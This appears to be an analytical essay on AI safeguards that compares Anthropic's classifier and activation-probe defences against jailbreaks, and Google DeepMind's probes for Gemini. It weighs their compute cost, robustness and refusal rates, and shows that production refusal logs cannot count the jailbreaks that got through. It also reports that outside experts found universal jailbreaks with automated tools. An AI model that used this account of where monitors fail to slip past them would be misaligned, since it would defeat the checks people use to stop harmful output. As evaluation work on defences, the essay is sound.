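| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
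| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Using a probe greatly reduces the computing required. If the first system added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues measured for similar classifiers, the last would add less than 1%.

The evidence for greater robustness is much weaker. At the rate for the two text classifiers, testers would expect to find about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding one is almost no evidence that the probe helped. Even compared with the first system, a result this good would occur about 15% of the time if the two were equally vulnerable. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

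The claim about refusals also depends on which systems are compared. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for a different set of classifiers. Among the four systems in the table, the final one refused somewhat more than the two before it.

A separate experiment is better evidence that the probe helps. The researchers tested the classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe, which read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, beat the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's were, so the probe seems to pick up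 different signs of harm.

This study compared surface and internal defences on the same attacks and at the same refusal rate, and its results support using both. However, the attackers could not adapt to the probe, because the exchanges were recordings. The researchers also chose the weight for each combination on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, although equal weights did nearly as well. Finally, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which a refusal rate for ordinary chats would not show.

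Anthropic then ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment, where a system scores requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05%. In 10 million requests, that comes to 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at least 4,900 of the refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the flagged requests were harmful.

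OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether content concerns a sensitive subject, such as biology, and a second classifier, which takes more compute, examines what the first passes on. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for attempts to obtain forbidden content.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The researchers studied requests for help with cyberattacks and found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. New probe designs reduced this problem, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other changes, such as conversations over several turns. The researchers too found that combining a probe with a language-model classifier gave the best accuracy for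 the computation used. Two companies have therefore reached much the same design for different kinds of harm, though each evaluated its own system.

### Failures that nobody counts

A log of refusals contains only the requests that a detector flagged. A jailbreak that gets past both the probe and the classifier is treated as an ordinary request. Production traffic can therefore show how often a defence interferes with users and how much computing it needs, but not what share of attacks it stops. A low refusal rate could mean that there were few attacks or that the system missed them.

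Reading a sample of the unflagged requests would hardly help when attacks are so rare. In the example of 10 million requests, the detector misses five harmful ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 random unflagged requests would have about a 0.5% chance of finding any of them.

Companies therefore pay people to attack their systems, and can then check which attacks succeed. The result depends on who takes part and what tools they have. In Anthropic's tests of the cascade with two text classifiers, no paid participant found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside that programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak, but participants spent more time on the first prototype.

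Anthropic's tests also covered only weapons information, so the refusal figures would not include any hijacked instructions or degraded answers in the same month of traffic.
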